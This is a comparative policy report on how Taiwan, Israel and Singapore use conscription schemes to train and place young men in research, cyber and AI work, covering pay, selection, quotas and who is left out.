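A man born in 2003 who finishes a master's in machine learning in June 2027 can do four months of military training and then take any job, or he can agree terms with a chip company that spring and enter research service after graduation. Eighteen months later, he will have received 14 months of negotiated pay on either route.

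Research service pays a conscript slightly more than military service over the first four months. During basic training he earns a private's rate of NT$6,990 a month. If soldiers on the four-month term earn the same, he earns more than they do only in the remaining three months or so. He then receives NT$25,965 a month, but NT$13,275 of that is an allowance for food, housing and transport, which the army would provide in kind. The other NT$12,690 is salary, so he gains about 3 × (12,690 − 6,990) = NT$17,100. That is less than a third of the average monthly salary in front-end chip manufacturing, which was NT$61,266 in 2023 according to *Semiconductor Human Resource Development Measures and Activities in Taiwan* (2026), a report from JST, Japan's science and technology agency.

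A student who takes a research job in place of military service spends a few weeks in training instead of four months and has a job settled before he graduates, but he gives up the freedom to change employers for over a year. A cautious student may find this worthwhile. JST found in interviews that companies already approach the best students before they graduate, so a very strong student has less reason to accept.

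A man who completes a bachelor's in computer science that same month and was born in January 2005 owes a year in the armed forces. He can try to spend it as a reserve officer or sergeant, under an examination scheme that the defence ministry is bringing back in 2027. *94年次役男看過來！預官制度明年回歸 月薪上看6萬* (金, 2026) reports that a second lieutenant with a leadership post in a front-line combat unit will earn NT$60,360 a month, close to that average chip salary. But he would earn far less during training, and he would lead soldiers instead of doing research.

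If he stays on for a master's, he will still owe his year of service in 2029. A classmate born a few weeks earlier, in December 2004, may then be able to start laboratory work almost immediately.

### Who receives the places

For 2025 the cabinet allowed 2,600 men to enter research service, the same number as in 2023. The ministry gave employers permission to recruit for many more posts than that, as a January 2025 briefing by 內政部役政司 shows:

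| Type of employer | Employers | Places | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor companies | 106 | 2,212 | 47.8% |
| Other private companies | 284 | 1,995 | 43.1% |
| Research institutes run by foundations | 9 | 170 | 3.7% |
| Government agencies | 7 | 77 | 1.7% |
| Universities | 16 | 70 | 1.5% |
| Public research institute | 1 | 61 | 1.3% |
| Institute run as an administrative corporation | 1 | 43 | 0.9% |
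| Total | 424 | 4,628 | 100% |

With 4,628 openings and over 4,000 eligible candidates, the scheme seems to be limited by the cabinet's quota, which leaves at least two in five openings empty. In 2023, the Interior Ministry's conscription department (內政部役政司) counted 5,185 openings, 52.2% of them in the chip industry. If candidates prefer famous chip makers such as TSMC and MediaTek, the industry's share of the men will be higher than its share of the openings.

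The quota for 2026 is harder to establish. Under the ministry's rules for 2027, the cabinet sets the total. *搶高階人才！ 116年度研發替代役員額8月3日開放申請* (王, 2026) relays from the ministry's July 2026 announcement that over 4,000 people apply each year, but gives no quota.

A small share of places goes directly to defence research. The administrative corporation with 43 places is probably the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, Taiwan's main weapons developer, which takes part in the scheme. Administrative corporations had 80 places in 2023. Some private employers, including an aerospace company and a shipbuilder, also do military work, so defence's total share is higher.

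These figures do not include a separate count of AI posts, because the official list of industries has no AI category. The ministry did, however, name AI among the scheme's key industries in July 2026, according to 中央社's *半導體AI研發替代役 8/3開放用人單位員額申請* (2026).

The closest available measure of AI posts is the subject that employers most want a recruit to have studied. Software development accounted for 18.1% of the posts employers requested for 2025, up from 16.1% for 2023. If the same shares applied to the places granted, there were about 840 software posts in 2025 and 835 in 2023, so the share rose almost entirely because the total number of places fell. This measure includes many software posts that have little to do with AI and misses some electrical engineers who design AI chips.

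A single post can be just as hard to classify. Chunghwa Telecom (中華電信) had 48 places for 2025. One of its network posts accepted any of six skills, including machine-learning programming and database management, so the recruit might train models to detect attacks on the network or might not train models at all.

### Patents, papers and what they count

Between 2008 and late 2024, more than 51,000 men took part in the program at over 1,775 employers, according to Taipei Times. The interior ministry credited them with 5,336 patents and 10,475 papers, or about one patent for every ten participants and one paper for every five.

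These averages do not show what the scheme added. Most participants come from Taiwan's best universities and go to companies that patent heavily. Without the scheme, many would probably have served four months in the army, then taken similar jobs and done similar research. A patent may also come from a team with only one conscript. A low average does not prove failure either, since much industrial research never leads to a patent or a paper. A fairer test would compare the conscripts with women who took the same degrees and joined the same companies, because women owe no service.

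The totals also depend on how officials count. In July 2026 the ministry reported a total of 6,346 patents, about 1,000 more than some 20 months earlier. With 2,600 men entering each year, that is roughly one new patent for every four entrants over the period. Recent recruits may be more productive, but the increase could also come from a backlog of older inventions or better reporting.

The claim about the programme's economic value is even weaker. Taipei Times reported that the programme had generated more than NT$100 billion in production value so far, whereas Taiwan News had earlier reported the same sum as an annual figure. Over the life of the programme, the annual figure would imply a total more than ten times larger.

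### Bound labour for rich companies

One could object that the state supplies wealthy companies with workers who cannot easily leave. Chip makers receive nearly half the places, yet they do not have unusual trouble recruiting. JST gives a vacancy rate of 2.9% for electronic component makers in August 2024, against 2.84% for the whole economy, and attributes this to their success in attracting talent.

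Some of the work may also not be research in the usual sense. Improving an existing production process qualifies, and the January 2025 briefing told employers to warn candidates at interview about shift work, including night shifts. Employers and conscripts had often understood the working conditions differently, according to the briefing.

The labour is not especially cheap, though. The monthly fee for a man with a master's is about NT$15,000 below the average front-end chip salary, but a new graduate would normally earn less than the average, and the fee applies for only about three months. Under the old three-year term, this stage lasted about 11 months, so the complaint about cheap labour was stronger then. Today the employer benefits mainly from the 14 months that follow, when the man can move to another employer only through an official transfer procedure.

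The government replies that employers pay for the conscripts they use, and that the scheme gives graduates stable work while helping industry to innovate. Its rules give conscripts some protection by limiting them to half of an employer's research staff and by allocating more places to employers that pay well and fewer to those that breach labour law. NTU, one of the employers, presents service as training that includes courses and conferences, and offers to help conscripts find a research post afterwards.

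The ministry also points out that nearly 70% of conscripts stay with their employer once they are free to leave, which is fair evidence that most do not feel trapped. But when the ministry scores employers on retention, it counts a man as having stayed after only three months. If the national figure uses the same test, it shows little about longer careers.

A conscript has the least protection when his employer breaks the rules. If a company lends him to an affiliate without permission and the ministry judges the breach serious, the company can lose its places. The conscript also loses his research post and has to finish his term in general substitute service.

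## Early selection and long technical service: Israel

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) look for technical talent among schoolchildren and usually choose recruits by the time they turn 18, whereas South Korea and Taiwan mostly wait for graduates. A small group then studies for a degree and owes the armed forces about six years of work. Others go straight from school into intelligence and computing units, where some build working systems at 19.

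### How the army finds technical recruits

In their second-last year of school, nearly all teenagers the army intends to draft receive a "first order", a summons to tests and interviews. After a further day of aptitude tests, candidates fill in a questionnaire about the jobs they would prefer. Units then run their own advanced screening, and the army tells recruits their placements before they enlist. The army's catalogue of school programmes, *תוכניות החינוך של צה"ל במסלולי טכנולוגיה* (2026), gives this timetable. Screening for intelligence work takes place early, in May of the second-last year.

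The Israeli army already needs test scores to decide who should be an infantryman, a mechanic or a medic, so searching them for future scientists probably adds little cost. A country without a general draft would have to persuade thousands of teenagers to sit the same tests.

Very few recruits reach the most selective units. Avner Paz Tzuk, a retired brigadier general, commanded Unit 81, which builds technology for Israel's intelligence agencies, from 2007 to 2010. He told Shulman (2021), in *Unit 81*, that about 10,000 of a year's eligible recruits met the initial criteria, several thousand reached the screening stage, and several hundred joined Unit 81 or similar units. Examiners gave candidates a complex problem and watched how they approached it. Any code in the exam was in a language the candidates did not know. Such a test favours people who learn quickly over those who have had good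 computing lessons, although a good school presumably still helps.

Recruiters watch for promising pupils from primary school onwards, according to *The U.S. Can Learn From Israel's Cognitive Meritocracy* (Balkus, 2024). Unit 8200, the signals-intelligence unit, and the degree programme Talpiot used to compete for the same teenagers, until their leaders agreed to search together and let each candidate choose between them. Some schools also run special science classes called Nachshon, which borrow Talpiot's approach to education, as Israel's education ministry explained in *תכנית נחשון* (2015).

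### Nine years in Talpiot

Talpiot grew out of the Yom Kippur War of 1973, which exposed a gap between Israel's military research and the needs of its troops. Felix Dothan and Shaul Yatziv of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem took a plan to the defence ministry, and the chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, ordered the army to carry it out in 1979, according to Globes' *Study* (2026). Balkus adds that planners had first wanted a research institute like Xerox PARC, the Californian laboratory that developed much of the modern personal computer. Israel could not afford one, but it had gifted 18-year-olds who were already required to serve.

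Talpiot, which selects teenagers who are outstanding at physics and mathematics, initially chose 25 recruits from up to 10,000 test-takers, after interviewing about 200 of them. It now takes 50 a year, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Nurturing Future Generations*. If 10,000 people still take the test, Talpiot accepts one in 200.

The written tests measure reasoning and creativity. At the interview, candidates have to solve logical puzzles and explain physical phenomena they were never taught at school. The selectors added a test of teamwork after many of the brilliant recruits in the first classes proved bad at it, and candidates now go through simulations that test leadership, motivation and cooperation. Daniel Gold, who heads the defence ministry's research directorate, personally approves each recruit.

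The recruit enlists at 18 and starts a degree at the Hebrew University in physics, mathematics, computer science or a combination. The course covers four years of material in about three. *Stars of Israel*, an older Jerusalem Post article, gives the length as three years and three months. The army removes cadets who fall behind, according to Beliefnet's *The World's Fastest Learning Curve*. Balkus reports that nearly a quarter of those selected fail to finish, so about 38 of 50 recruits would graduate.

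Besides studying for a degree, cadets spend time with units across the armed forces, so that someone who has studied signal processing also sees the problems a radar crew faces. Each cadet must identify a defence problem, propose an original solution, draw up a budget and build it. Balkus traces the Iron Dome missile-defence system to an early mock-up by a Talpiot student. The programme's officers write descriptions of research jobs based on each service's priorities and work out which cadet should fill each one.

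After graduation he owes another six years, usually in military research, although a few Talpiot graduates have become fighter pilots. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to recruit olim for hi-tech course*, another older report, says that graduates earn high salaries for five of those six years. He leaves at 27, the age at which the student without a draft in the earlier example finished a doctorate. He has six years of experience in applied research, but if he wants a doctorate he may only now be starting one, and may be unable to publish much of his work.

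The programme is small. The ministry counted 850 graduates by 2013. Balkus puts the total at roughly 2,000 in early 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's count, because even 50 graduates a year would have raised it only to about 1,400.

Evidence of what Talpiot gives the armed forces is thin. By 2013 about 10% of its graduates had won a major defence award. Brigadier General Benny Aminov, a senior official in the research directorate, told Globes that graduates share in three or four Israel Defense Prizes a year, but that his organisation had not studied the programme's impact on defence. The prizes don't show how much the programme itself contributes, since people who pass such a demanding selection would probably do well in any research job, and Talpiot places them in the jobs where prizes are won. Researchers have paid much more attention to how often graduates start companies.

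### Study first, then serve

A Talpiot cadet is a soldier while he studies. In the academic reserve, a much broader scheme, the army defers a school-leaver's service so that he can take a degree first. He then serves the compulsory term plus three years as an academic officer. According to the IDF's guide to the scheme, applicants need a suitable school record, must take personality tests, and must score at least 590 in the Israeli university entrance test or 1170 in the American SAT. Those are good scores but far below Talpiot's standard. Participants can study subjects such as law, nursing and economics as well as engineering.

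The reserve also has elite tracks. The best known, Psagot, began in the late 1990s and takes roughly 100 students a year. One group studies electrical engineering and physics together, while the other takes a bachelor's degree in software engineering and a master's in computer science. Psagot trains engineers for the core of the army's development work, so its students specialise more than Talpiot's, who are meant to be able to move between fields.

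The most relevant track for AI may be Alonim, at the Technion, a technical university in Haifa. Its students take a bachelor's and a master's in data and information engineering. The army then places each graduate individually in an elite unit, according to the Technion's *Alonim Excellence Program*. The university also has a more unusual track for people who completed a bachelor's degree while still at school. According to the Technion, they spend four semesters on a master's with a thesis, then do 32 months of compulsory service and three more years in data research.

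Graduates can also apply through the "academization" track, which requires an average of at least 75 and adds two years to the compulsory term. It pays a one-time grant of 10,500 shekels and a higher salary than ordinary conscripts receive.

The table compares these routes for a man who starts at 18, takes no breaks and serves the current 32-month term. It assumes a four-year degree for the ordinary reserve and graduate tracks.

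| Route | Study or training first | Service that follows | Age at discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talpiot | 3 years 3 months, as a soldier | 6 years | 27 |
| Psagot | 4 years | 5 years 8 months | 27 |
| Ordinary academic reserve | 4 years | 5 years 8 months | 27 |
| Graduate ("academization") track | 4 years | 4 years 8 months | 26 |
| Technion master's for early graduates | 4 semesters | 5 years 8 months | 25 |
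| Direct entry to a technical unit | A course of some months | The rest of the 32 months, often plus 1 or 2 years | 20 to 22 |

Talpiot and the reserve give the state almost the same amount of work per graduate, at 72 and 68 months respectively. Talpiot also gives the army control over cadets' studies. The army sets the pace, sends cadets out to units between terms and prepares their jobs years ahead. The reserve is easier to expand because ordinary universities do the teaching.

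### Straight from school to Units 8200 and 81

Most technical units cannot wait for their recruits to earn a degree. In the Embassy of Israel's *Unit 8200 drives Israel's hi-tech boom* (2013), former deputy commander Nir Lempert described how Unit 8200 picks bright teenagers and trains them to solve problems in multidisciplinary teams. The unit was then the largest in the armed forces, so not all of it could be as selective as Talpiot. Some of its work already involved machine learning, and one former programmer described using techniques from the army to learn how shoppers behave from large amounts of data.

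Candidates for Unit 81 take an intensive course in offensive cyber techniques several months before they enlist. The best join the unit, and the others go to different intelligence and technological units. Pavel Gurvich, who entered in 2001, was in a class of 17. Instructors encouraged the students to solve each problem alone. Recruits to the unit work under officers who are mostly Talpiot graduates, so people from the army's two routes work together, and a self-taught 19-year-old programmer may report to a 23-year-old physicist.

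The army's computing school, Basmach, trains programmers for the rest of the forces. In 2013 Mamram, the army's main computing unit, ran a six-month course at its base near Tel Aviv, with classes from dawn into the night. Recruits learned programming, project management and teamwork. A man serving 32 months has 26 left for work after such a course, so he starts far sooner than if he had first taken a degree, but the course can hardly prepare him to design a new kind of AI model.

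### Responsibility at 19

Intelligence agencies bring Unit 81 a problem, and a team has to deliver a complete system, often including the hardware. Yevgeny Dibrov, who served there from about 19 to 22, compared each project to setting up a start-up inside the army, with a small budget and long hours. He avoided officer training because he would have missed too much of the work.

The unit sometimes gives several teams the same task and uses the most precise and reliable solution. Former members describe testing their products as though lives depended on them, which was sometimes true. Knowledge mattered more than rank, and most soldiers in the unit did not wear uniforms.

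Promotion could be fast. Tal Slobodkin, a Talpiot graduate, joined Unit 81's cyber team in 1999 as its seventh member. When he left seven years later, still in his twenties, he commanded more than 50 soldiers, and the cyber division had grown to several hundred people. Few civilian employers would put someone that young in charge of so many people, and even fewer would let a person without a degree work on their hardest technical problem.

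These accounts come largely from people who later founded or invested in companies and who benefit from the unit's reputation. Shulman noticed that they all repeated its motto "almost suspiciously". Military censorship also hides how many people served there, so outsiders cannot tell how typical their experience was. Some conscripts in technical units presumably spend much of their time maintaining old software. But the veterans agree on enough practical details to make it believable that the best units give very young people real problems and hold them responsible for the result.

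### AI units and courses set up in 2025 and 2026

The defence ministry opened an AI and Autonomy Administration at the turn of 2025, its first new administration in over two decades, according to the ministry's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025). The administration belongs to the same research directorate that runs Talpiot and Psagot, and coordinates work by military units, universities, defence companies and start-ups. Graduates of the two programmes are obvious candidates for its projects, although the ministry has not announced plans to reserve posts for them.

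In December 2025 the army reorganised the directorate that runs its computers, communications and cyber defence. Ynet's *IDF reveals new 'AI brigade' that will 'turn one tank into 100'* reports that a new division called Bina took over the computing school, Mamram and the army's centre of excellence for AI. The army closed Lotem, which had been its main software unit. One commander is now responsible for both training programmers and building AI systems, which should make it easier to update what the school teaches as the technology changes.

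One of Bina's projects is a system that transcribes military radio traffic within seconds, so a commander can ask a computer what is happening instead of waiting for reports. Another is meant to identify casualties faster, according to Fabian's *Focusing on AI and electronic warfare, IDF restructures computer service directorate*. In 2026 the division gained a unit called Alumot, which develops platforms for processing intelligence and delivering it to troops, Israel National News reported.

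The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, created the ministry's AI administration when he was the ministry's director general. In September 2026 he announced a separate branch for unmanned systems and AI, to open by early December. According to *Robotics wars* (Swan, 2026), it will oversee robots on land, in the air and at sea. CTech reported that the army had completed the plans the week before.

AI training has moved into schools as well. The army's 2026 catalogue includes an AI track of Magshimim, a three-year after-school programme for strong pupils. They study Python, data science, machine learning and the basics of neural networks for four hours a week, do substantial homework, and finish with a project supervised by a mentor from a university or company. Basmach's school programme, Nitzanim, also offers an AI specialisation. These courses could eventually supply the army with recruits who have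 already trained a model.

It is hard to say how much new talent these changes will produce, because much of the 2025 reorganisation put existing units under different commanders and the public announcements don't give the number of conscripts working on AI. Long training also adds a delay. A Talpiot recruit who enlisted in 2026 will finish his degree around the end of 2029 and serve until about 2035. Because AI is changing so fast, the mathematics he learns will probably stay useful longer than any of the tools.

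### Conditions that make it work

Testing nearly every draftee gives the army a large pool to choose from. If it tested only a random half of them, it would find half as many candidates above any given score, and Talpiot would have to lower its standard or leave places empty. A volunteer programme would lose fewer strong candidates than that, because many gifted teenagers would come forward anyway, but it would still miss those who had never thought of themselves as scientists or whose schools had never heard of the programme.

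Talpiot's degree takes 39 months, seven months longer than a man's entire compulsory term. Without the six additional years of service that Talpiot requires, the army would pay to train scientists and lose them before they did any work. Unit 81's complex projects also require experience, so many of its soldiers stay for a year or two after their compulsory term.

The recruits also need difficult work. Israel's conflicts regularly create urgent problems, and engineers often learn within days whether a solution worked. *Israel creates hub to hasten military AI, autonomy research* (Greenberg, 2025) reports that the army called up roughly 360,000 reservists after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and that about a third of them served more than 150 days. Officials hoped that AI and autonomous systems would let the army fight with fewer people. A country at peace could set its conscripts realistic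 exercises, but the conscripts would have less reason to work 14 hours a day, and their commanders would have less reason to trust a 20-year-old's prototype.

War can also take talent away from technical work. In its catalogue, the army tells its school coordinators that combat is always the forces' first priority, even as they steer able pupils towards technology. A fit 18-year-old with excellent scores is valuable to the infantry too. The catalogue lists technology programmes for some combat soldiers at discharge, which may help their careers but come too late to benefit the technical units.

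All this makes the Israeli model difficult to copy in parts. South Korea modelled a programme on Talpiot, but a country that copies only the degree course may end up with just an expensive scholarship. Other countries can more easily apply the general lesson that a state can find and train exceptional people before university, although this does not prove that the state should then keep them in service until age 27.

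### Who is left out

The army tests nearly everyone it drafts, but this leaves out many young Israelis. Arab citizens make up about a fifth of the population. The army drafts Druze and Circassian men, but most other Arab citizens have no duty to serve and few volunteer. Ultra-Orthodox Jews make up roughly a seventh of the population, and most of their young men do not serve either, even though the law that exempted them has lapsed.

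Together the two groups account for about a third of Israelis. If scientific talent is spread evenly, a search that covered everyone would reach a talent pool about 50% larger than the present one. The loss of future recruits may be greater, since ultra-Orthodox families have many children. People outside the system also miss the training, early experience and contacts that a technical unit provides, all of which matter in the Israeli technology industry.

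Drafting more ultra-Orthodox men would not quickly put many of them in AI units, because a large share of ultra-Orthodox boys' schools teach little mathematics or English. Arab volunteers face different obstacles. Many in their community regard the army as hostile, and a technical post may require a security clearance. Odem, a defence ministry boarding school described below, accepts only pupils who are liable for the draft, so most Arab teenagers cannot apply.

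Family background matters among draftees too. Preparation for the most selective programmes can start at 14 or earlier, and children whose parents served in Unit 8200 will hear about it sooner than others. According to Balkus, one boarding school for gifted pupils, the Israeli Arts and Science Academy, supplies 7% of a Talpiot class. That is three or four people out of 50, a large share for a single school. The army publishes free practice material for its tests, which helps pupils whose parents cannot pay for coaching, provided they know about it.

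Women have faced a different barrier. Their compulsory term is shorter, so they must add more time to reach the same total. A four-year commitment today adds 16 months to a man's compulsory service and 24 months to a woman's, which doubles hers. Assaf Rappaport, who served in Unit 81 from 2006 to 2010, cited this extra time and the smaller pool of female candidates as reasons the unit had far fewer women than men. The graduate track still requires women to serve on the same terms as men.

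Long hours probably discouraged some as well. Sarah Levy, a Talpiot graduate in Unit 81, worked 14-hour days and weekends until she had a child at 26. She then ran the cyber division from 7:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. and found she got just as much done. Her experience suggests that habit explained at least some of the unit's well-known overwork.

Women are much better represented in the army's computing directorate, where they make up nearly half of the personnel and 40% of senior commanders, according to Fabian. These figures cover 33 technological professions, including communications and networking, and half of the directorate's personnel serve with other parts of the forces. The share of women among AI system designers could be much lower.

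### Programmes meant to widen entry

The army and its partners now try to reach pupils before they receive the first order. The broadest programme in the catalogue is Gesharim, which means "bridges". It is taught during ordinary lessons in the three years of middle school, in dozens of municipalities in poorer or more remote areas, and has no entrance test. Soldiers from the education corps teach programming, app development and the basics of AI. Pupils who do well can take an aptitude test for more advanced classes.

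Magshimim's cyber track then takes strong high-school pupils from these areas, who meet for three hours twice a week in groups of 15. The programme selects them through a learning task and an interview. They need no previous knowledge and receive a laptop for the course, but they pay a fee unless they get a scholarship. Graduates receive invitations to screening for units such as 8200 and 81, and help preparing for it. A sister programme, Mamriot, does much the same for girls.

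According to the catalogue, about 70% of graduates of each programme obtain cyber or technology posts in prestigious units. That rate is very high compared with the several hundred of 10,000 promising candidates who used to reach Unit 81 and similar units each year, but "technology posts" covers far more jobs, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Even so, some teenagers from poorer regions are clearly obtaining these posts.

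Some Magshimim graduates would have reached a technical unit through the ordinary tests, because the programme accepts pupils who learn fast and are willing to give up two afternoons a week for three years. The 70% figure also appears to count only those who finished, so part of the result is a selection effect. The organisers could get a better estimate of the programme's effect by comparing pupils who barely passed the entrance process with those who barely failed. That comparison would not show whether the programme adds technical recruits overall or mainly changes who gets a fixed number of posts. If it mainly changes who gets them, it would make access fairer without increasing the country's supply of AI specialists.

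Odem takes this approach furthest. The state selects pupils in the ninth grade, without asking for their school marks, and pays for three years at a boarding school in the Golan Heights. The pupils then study electrical engineering at the Technion for four years, if they meet its entry standard, and serve for six years in the technological units of the army or the security services Shin Bet and Mossad. A pupil who enters at 15 can expect to leave at 28. Free board and tuition remove most of the financial barrier, but 14-year-olds and their parents have to plan about 14 years ahead.

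None of the catalogue's 11 programmes specifically targets Arab or ultra-Orthodox pupils, though Gesharim may reach some through their local schools. The army otherwise looks for more talent among the people it already drafts.

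## Technical service combined with a degree: Singapore

In Singapore, selected conscripts work on military software for four years, attend university classes during that time and leave with up to half a degree completed. Israel's degree programmes generally put study before technical service.

These conscripts join the Digital and Intelligence Service, which the Singapore Armed Forces set up in October 2022 as a fourth service beside the army, navy and air force. *SAF sets up new Digital and Intelligence Service* (Teo, 2022) describes it as a merger of the forces' intelligence, communications and cyber units. The service also has a centre that builds software with machine learning, which the colonel in charge of the merger compared to a start-up.

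Conscripts can enter through two specialist tracks. Cyber specialists investigate attacks, analyse malicious software and probe networks for weaknesses, while digital specialists build software and AI models. The Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) calls arrangements that combine this work with study "work-learn schemes".

Teo reported that the service would get a training command in 2023, but it opened only on 6 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *SAF's Digital and Intelligence Service launches new training command* (2026). One of the command's schools will work with universities and companies to keep its teaching up to date with industry.

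### Four years as a digital specialist

A student who finishes school in 2027 and wants to work on AI applies about a year before he enlists. Shortlisted applicants take tests of aptitude and digital skills, according to the Digital and Intelligence Service's *Digital Specialist (DigiSpec)*. Men of any medical grade can apply, including those unfit for the infantry. Applicants must also win a place on their own merit at Nanyang Technological University or Singapore Management University (SMU). The nine eligible degrees include data science and AI at Nanyang, and computer science with an AI track at SMU.

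Singapore waits for teenagers to apply, whereas Israel screens nearly all its draftees for talent. Singapore also expects applicants to know something about AI and computing already, which must favour boys who learned to program at school or at home.

The service offers successful applicants a contract before they enlist. A student who declines it serves the ordinary two years. If he signs, he does basic training and a vocational course, and then goes to whichever unit needs him. His job might be preparing data, training and evaluating AI models, writing software or designing user interfaces. (Singapore's AI safety institute, a public body that tests AI systems, also needs people who can evaluate models.)

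Goh Hern Yee enlisted in April 2025 and was 19 when he graduated as a sergeant the following February. He trains at the armed forces' Artificial Intelligence Centre, where his next task was to train models to classify images, according to Batam News Asia's *SAF Cyber Graduates* (2026). His degree is in information systems, and SMU reports that he was taking courses in web development and database management. Goh found that the military training often went deeper than his university courses, although he had completed only one full semester by then. His work is applied machine learning, but other digital specialists may do little with AI.

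A Nanyang student attends for one semester a year and works the rest of the year. An SMU student studies full-time for one term and then takes two courses a term for six more terms, which usually means two half-days a week on campus. Under either schedule, a student can earn up to 50% of his credits, and MINDEF pays the tuition fees until the contract ends.

He starts on a conscript's allowance and moves to a regular soldier's salary after serving a minimum period. The service calls this salary competitive but does not publish the amount. After the four years he owes no further full-time service, though he still has reserve duty.

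### The cyber track and the polytechnics

The cyber track is older and offers more ways to join. Recruits who do well enough in the tests can sign up for three or four years as specialists, while others may serve the normal two years as cyber operators. According to the Digital and Intelligence Service's *Cyber Specialist (CySpec)*, operators only monitor and assess threats, whereas specialists also do forensics and test networks by attacking them. *Pioneer*, the ministry's magazine, reported that the first group of 56 specialists trained for 35 weeks. A course that long would leave a two-year conscript little time to use the training.

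Polytechnic students have a separate scheme, which lasts three years and three months. Participants enlist a year before their classmates, and their service replaces the internship that would have filled their final year. Although their term is longer, they are discharged at about the same time as classmates who finish the diploma first and then serve two years.

A student who fails the cyber course also fails his internship, and has to leave the forces, repeat the final year and enlist again without a place in the scheme. If he quits early, none of the time he served before his classmates enlisted counts towards his required service. These terms come from the Digital and Intelligence Service, which also vets applicants for security clearance.

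*Defenders of cyberspace and sea* (Jong, 2026) follows one of these students, Khaimelruzzaman Kamaruzzaman of Temasek Polytechnic. In the course's final exercise, he and his teammates worked almost 14 hours a day for a week to investigate a simulated attack. He then joined a unit that responds to real attacks.

### Partners and published numbers

MINDEF began with one university and has added partners every few years. *New cyber defence scheme for NSFs to be launched* (Teo, 2018) describes the plan for the first scheme. MINDEF signed up the National University of Singapore in 2020. MINDEF (2022) announced the digital scheme with Nanyang, and the first recruits enlisted in April 2023. Singapore Polytechnic piloted the polytechnic scheme. SMU provided the estimate for the newest university partner.

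| Start | Track | Partner | Published intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Cyber | Singapore Institute of Technology | About 60 specialists in the first year, rising to about 90 a year (planned) |
| May 2020 | Cyber | National University of Singapore | None |
| March 2022 | Digital | Nanyang Technological University | None |
| April 2024 | Polytechnic cyber | Singapore Polytechnic, later four others | None |
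| August 2025 | Cyber and digital | SMU | About 50 a year (expected) |

Actual enrolment is harder to establish. About 850 conscripts enrolled in ten work-learn schemes between 2018 and February 2026, according to MINDEF's *Updates to Initiatives for NSFs and NSmen* (2026). These include schemes for medics, army technicians and naval engineers, and MINDEF does not publish a figure for each scheme. It also does not say how many of the roughly 60 students in its five early-enlistment schemes chose cyber work.

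The ten schemes together took in 850 people over eight years, an average of about 106 a year. That is well under 1% of the 15,000 to 20,000 conscripts Singapore takes in annually, according to Human Resources Online's *Ministry of Defence Singapore to recruit about 3,000 uniformed and non-uniformed personnel*. Digital specialists are probably a minority of the 850, because their scheme accepted its first recruits five years after the cyber scheme began.

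MINDEF's *898 Graduate as SAF Specialists and Military Experts* (2025) lists 59 graduates in the Digital and Intelligence Service at the November 2025 graduation parade, and the ministry's notices for the February, May and August 2026 parades list 118, 88 and 82. The total of 347 in a year is more than three times the average annual enrolment in all the work-learn schemes. Unless enrolment has jumped recently, most of these graduates must have come through other routes, such as regular careers in intelligence.

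The acceptance rate is also unknown. In March 2026 Gerald Giam, an opposition member of parliament, asked how many servicemen had applied for the work-learn schemes and how many had succeeded. *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing to Parliamentary Question* (Chan, 2026) gives figures for a separate programme for reservists but none for these schemes. Without those figures, nobody outside the ministry can tell whether the schemes turn away many able applicants or have trouble filling their places.

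### What each side gets

The specialist and a conscript who serves first and studies later both need six years to finish a four-year degree and their full-time service.

| | Two years' service, then university | Digital specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | Full-time service | Service with part-time study |
| Years 3 and 4 | Full-time study | Service with part-time study, at regular pay |
| Years 5 and 6 | Full-time study | Full-time study |
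| Tuition paid by MINDEF | None | All fees in years 1 to 4 |

The specialist therefore gains pay, tuition and work experience without graduating later. He also avoids a two-year gap in his studies, which matters in a subject that depends on mathematics. However, he does not start a research career any sooner. If he enlists at 18 and goes on to a five-year doctorate, he still finishes at 29, like other Singaporean conscripts who take a doctorate.

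He also gives up some freedom. He has to choose his field at about 17 and study at one of two local universities, and a foreign university may not accept his credits. SMU lets him do exchanges and extra internships, but only in the last two years. A student who hopes to attend a leading American university might reasonably prefer to serve two years and leave.

The armed forces gain less than two extra years of operational work from a four-year contract, because some of the time goes to study. If a cyber specialist at Nanyang spends ten months in basic and specialist training and is away for four months in each of four semesters, 48 − 10 − 16 = 22 months remain for operational work. A two-year conscript with the same training would have 14. The SMU timetable suits the forces better, leaving 24 to 29 months on the same assumptions, depending on whether classes take up two full days a week or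 two half-days.

So the state pays two years of salary and four years of tuition for roughly 8 to 15 more months of skilled work. That may still be a good deal, since the extra months come at the end, when the serviceman has the most experience. The forces can also recall him as a trained reservist. But they cannot extend his contract, so to keep him full-time they must persuade him to choose a military career while technology companies compete to hire him.

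### Why Singapore rarely defers talented people

Singapore lets men defer service for school and polytechnic courses but not for university, even if they have already begun a degree, according to *Deferment for studies*, guidance from CMPB, the country's enlistment office.

Ng Eng Hen, then defence minister, explained the principle in 2018 after he refused to defer Ben Davis, a 17-year-old footballer with a contract at the English club Fulham. Davis's father would not say when his son would return to serve. Ng (2018) said in *Oral Reply by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* that the law is "blind to talent" and that the ministry defers people only when this serves Singapore's interest. He named three sportsmen (two swimmers and a sailor) who had qualified for deferment because they were training for the Olympics.

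Medical students are the main academic exception. The armed forces let them interrupt service to finish their degrees because the military needs doctors, and withdraw the privilege when it no longer does. They stopped granting it to dental students after 1989, and to medical students overseas in 1992, once Singapore could train enough doctors itself. About 580 conscripts a year interrupted their service for university between 2018 and 2022, 520 of them to study in Singapore, according to Gutzy Asia's *About 580 National Servicemen disrupted annually for university studies* (2023). Medical students presumably make up much of the total.

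A future AI researcher would struggle to make the same case. A doctor must qualify before he can treat soldiers, but a programmer can be useful after some months of training, so the armed forces don't need to release him to study first.

The state enforces the rule strictly. By August 2018, courts had jailed 13 men under sentencing rules introduced in 2017. Some of them had wanted to finish a degree before serving. In 2026, a 23-year-old who thought he could serve after university in China was fined and lost his permanent residence (CNA, *Man defaulted on national service, loses PR status and gets fined*, 2026). Ng argued in 2022 that a state that punishes defaulters so harshly must grant exceptions sparingly and justify them openly.

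This policy largely explains why Singapore has no equivalent of South Korea's company research jobs. A graduate who spent his service at a private laboratory would be advancing his own career while others trained as soldiers, which Ng's principle rules out. Singapore also enlists men before they have the degrees such a laboratory would want. Its conscript cohorts are shrinking too, according to CNA's *Greater share of national servicemen to shoulder leadership roles as cohorts shrink* (2026), so it has few soldiers to spare.

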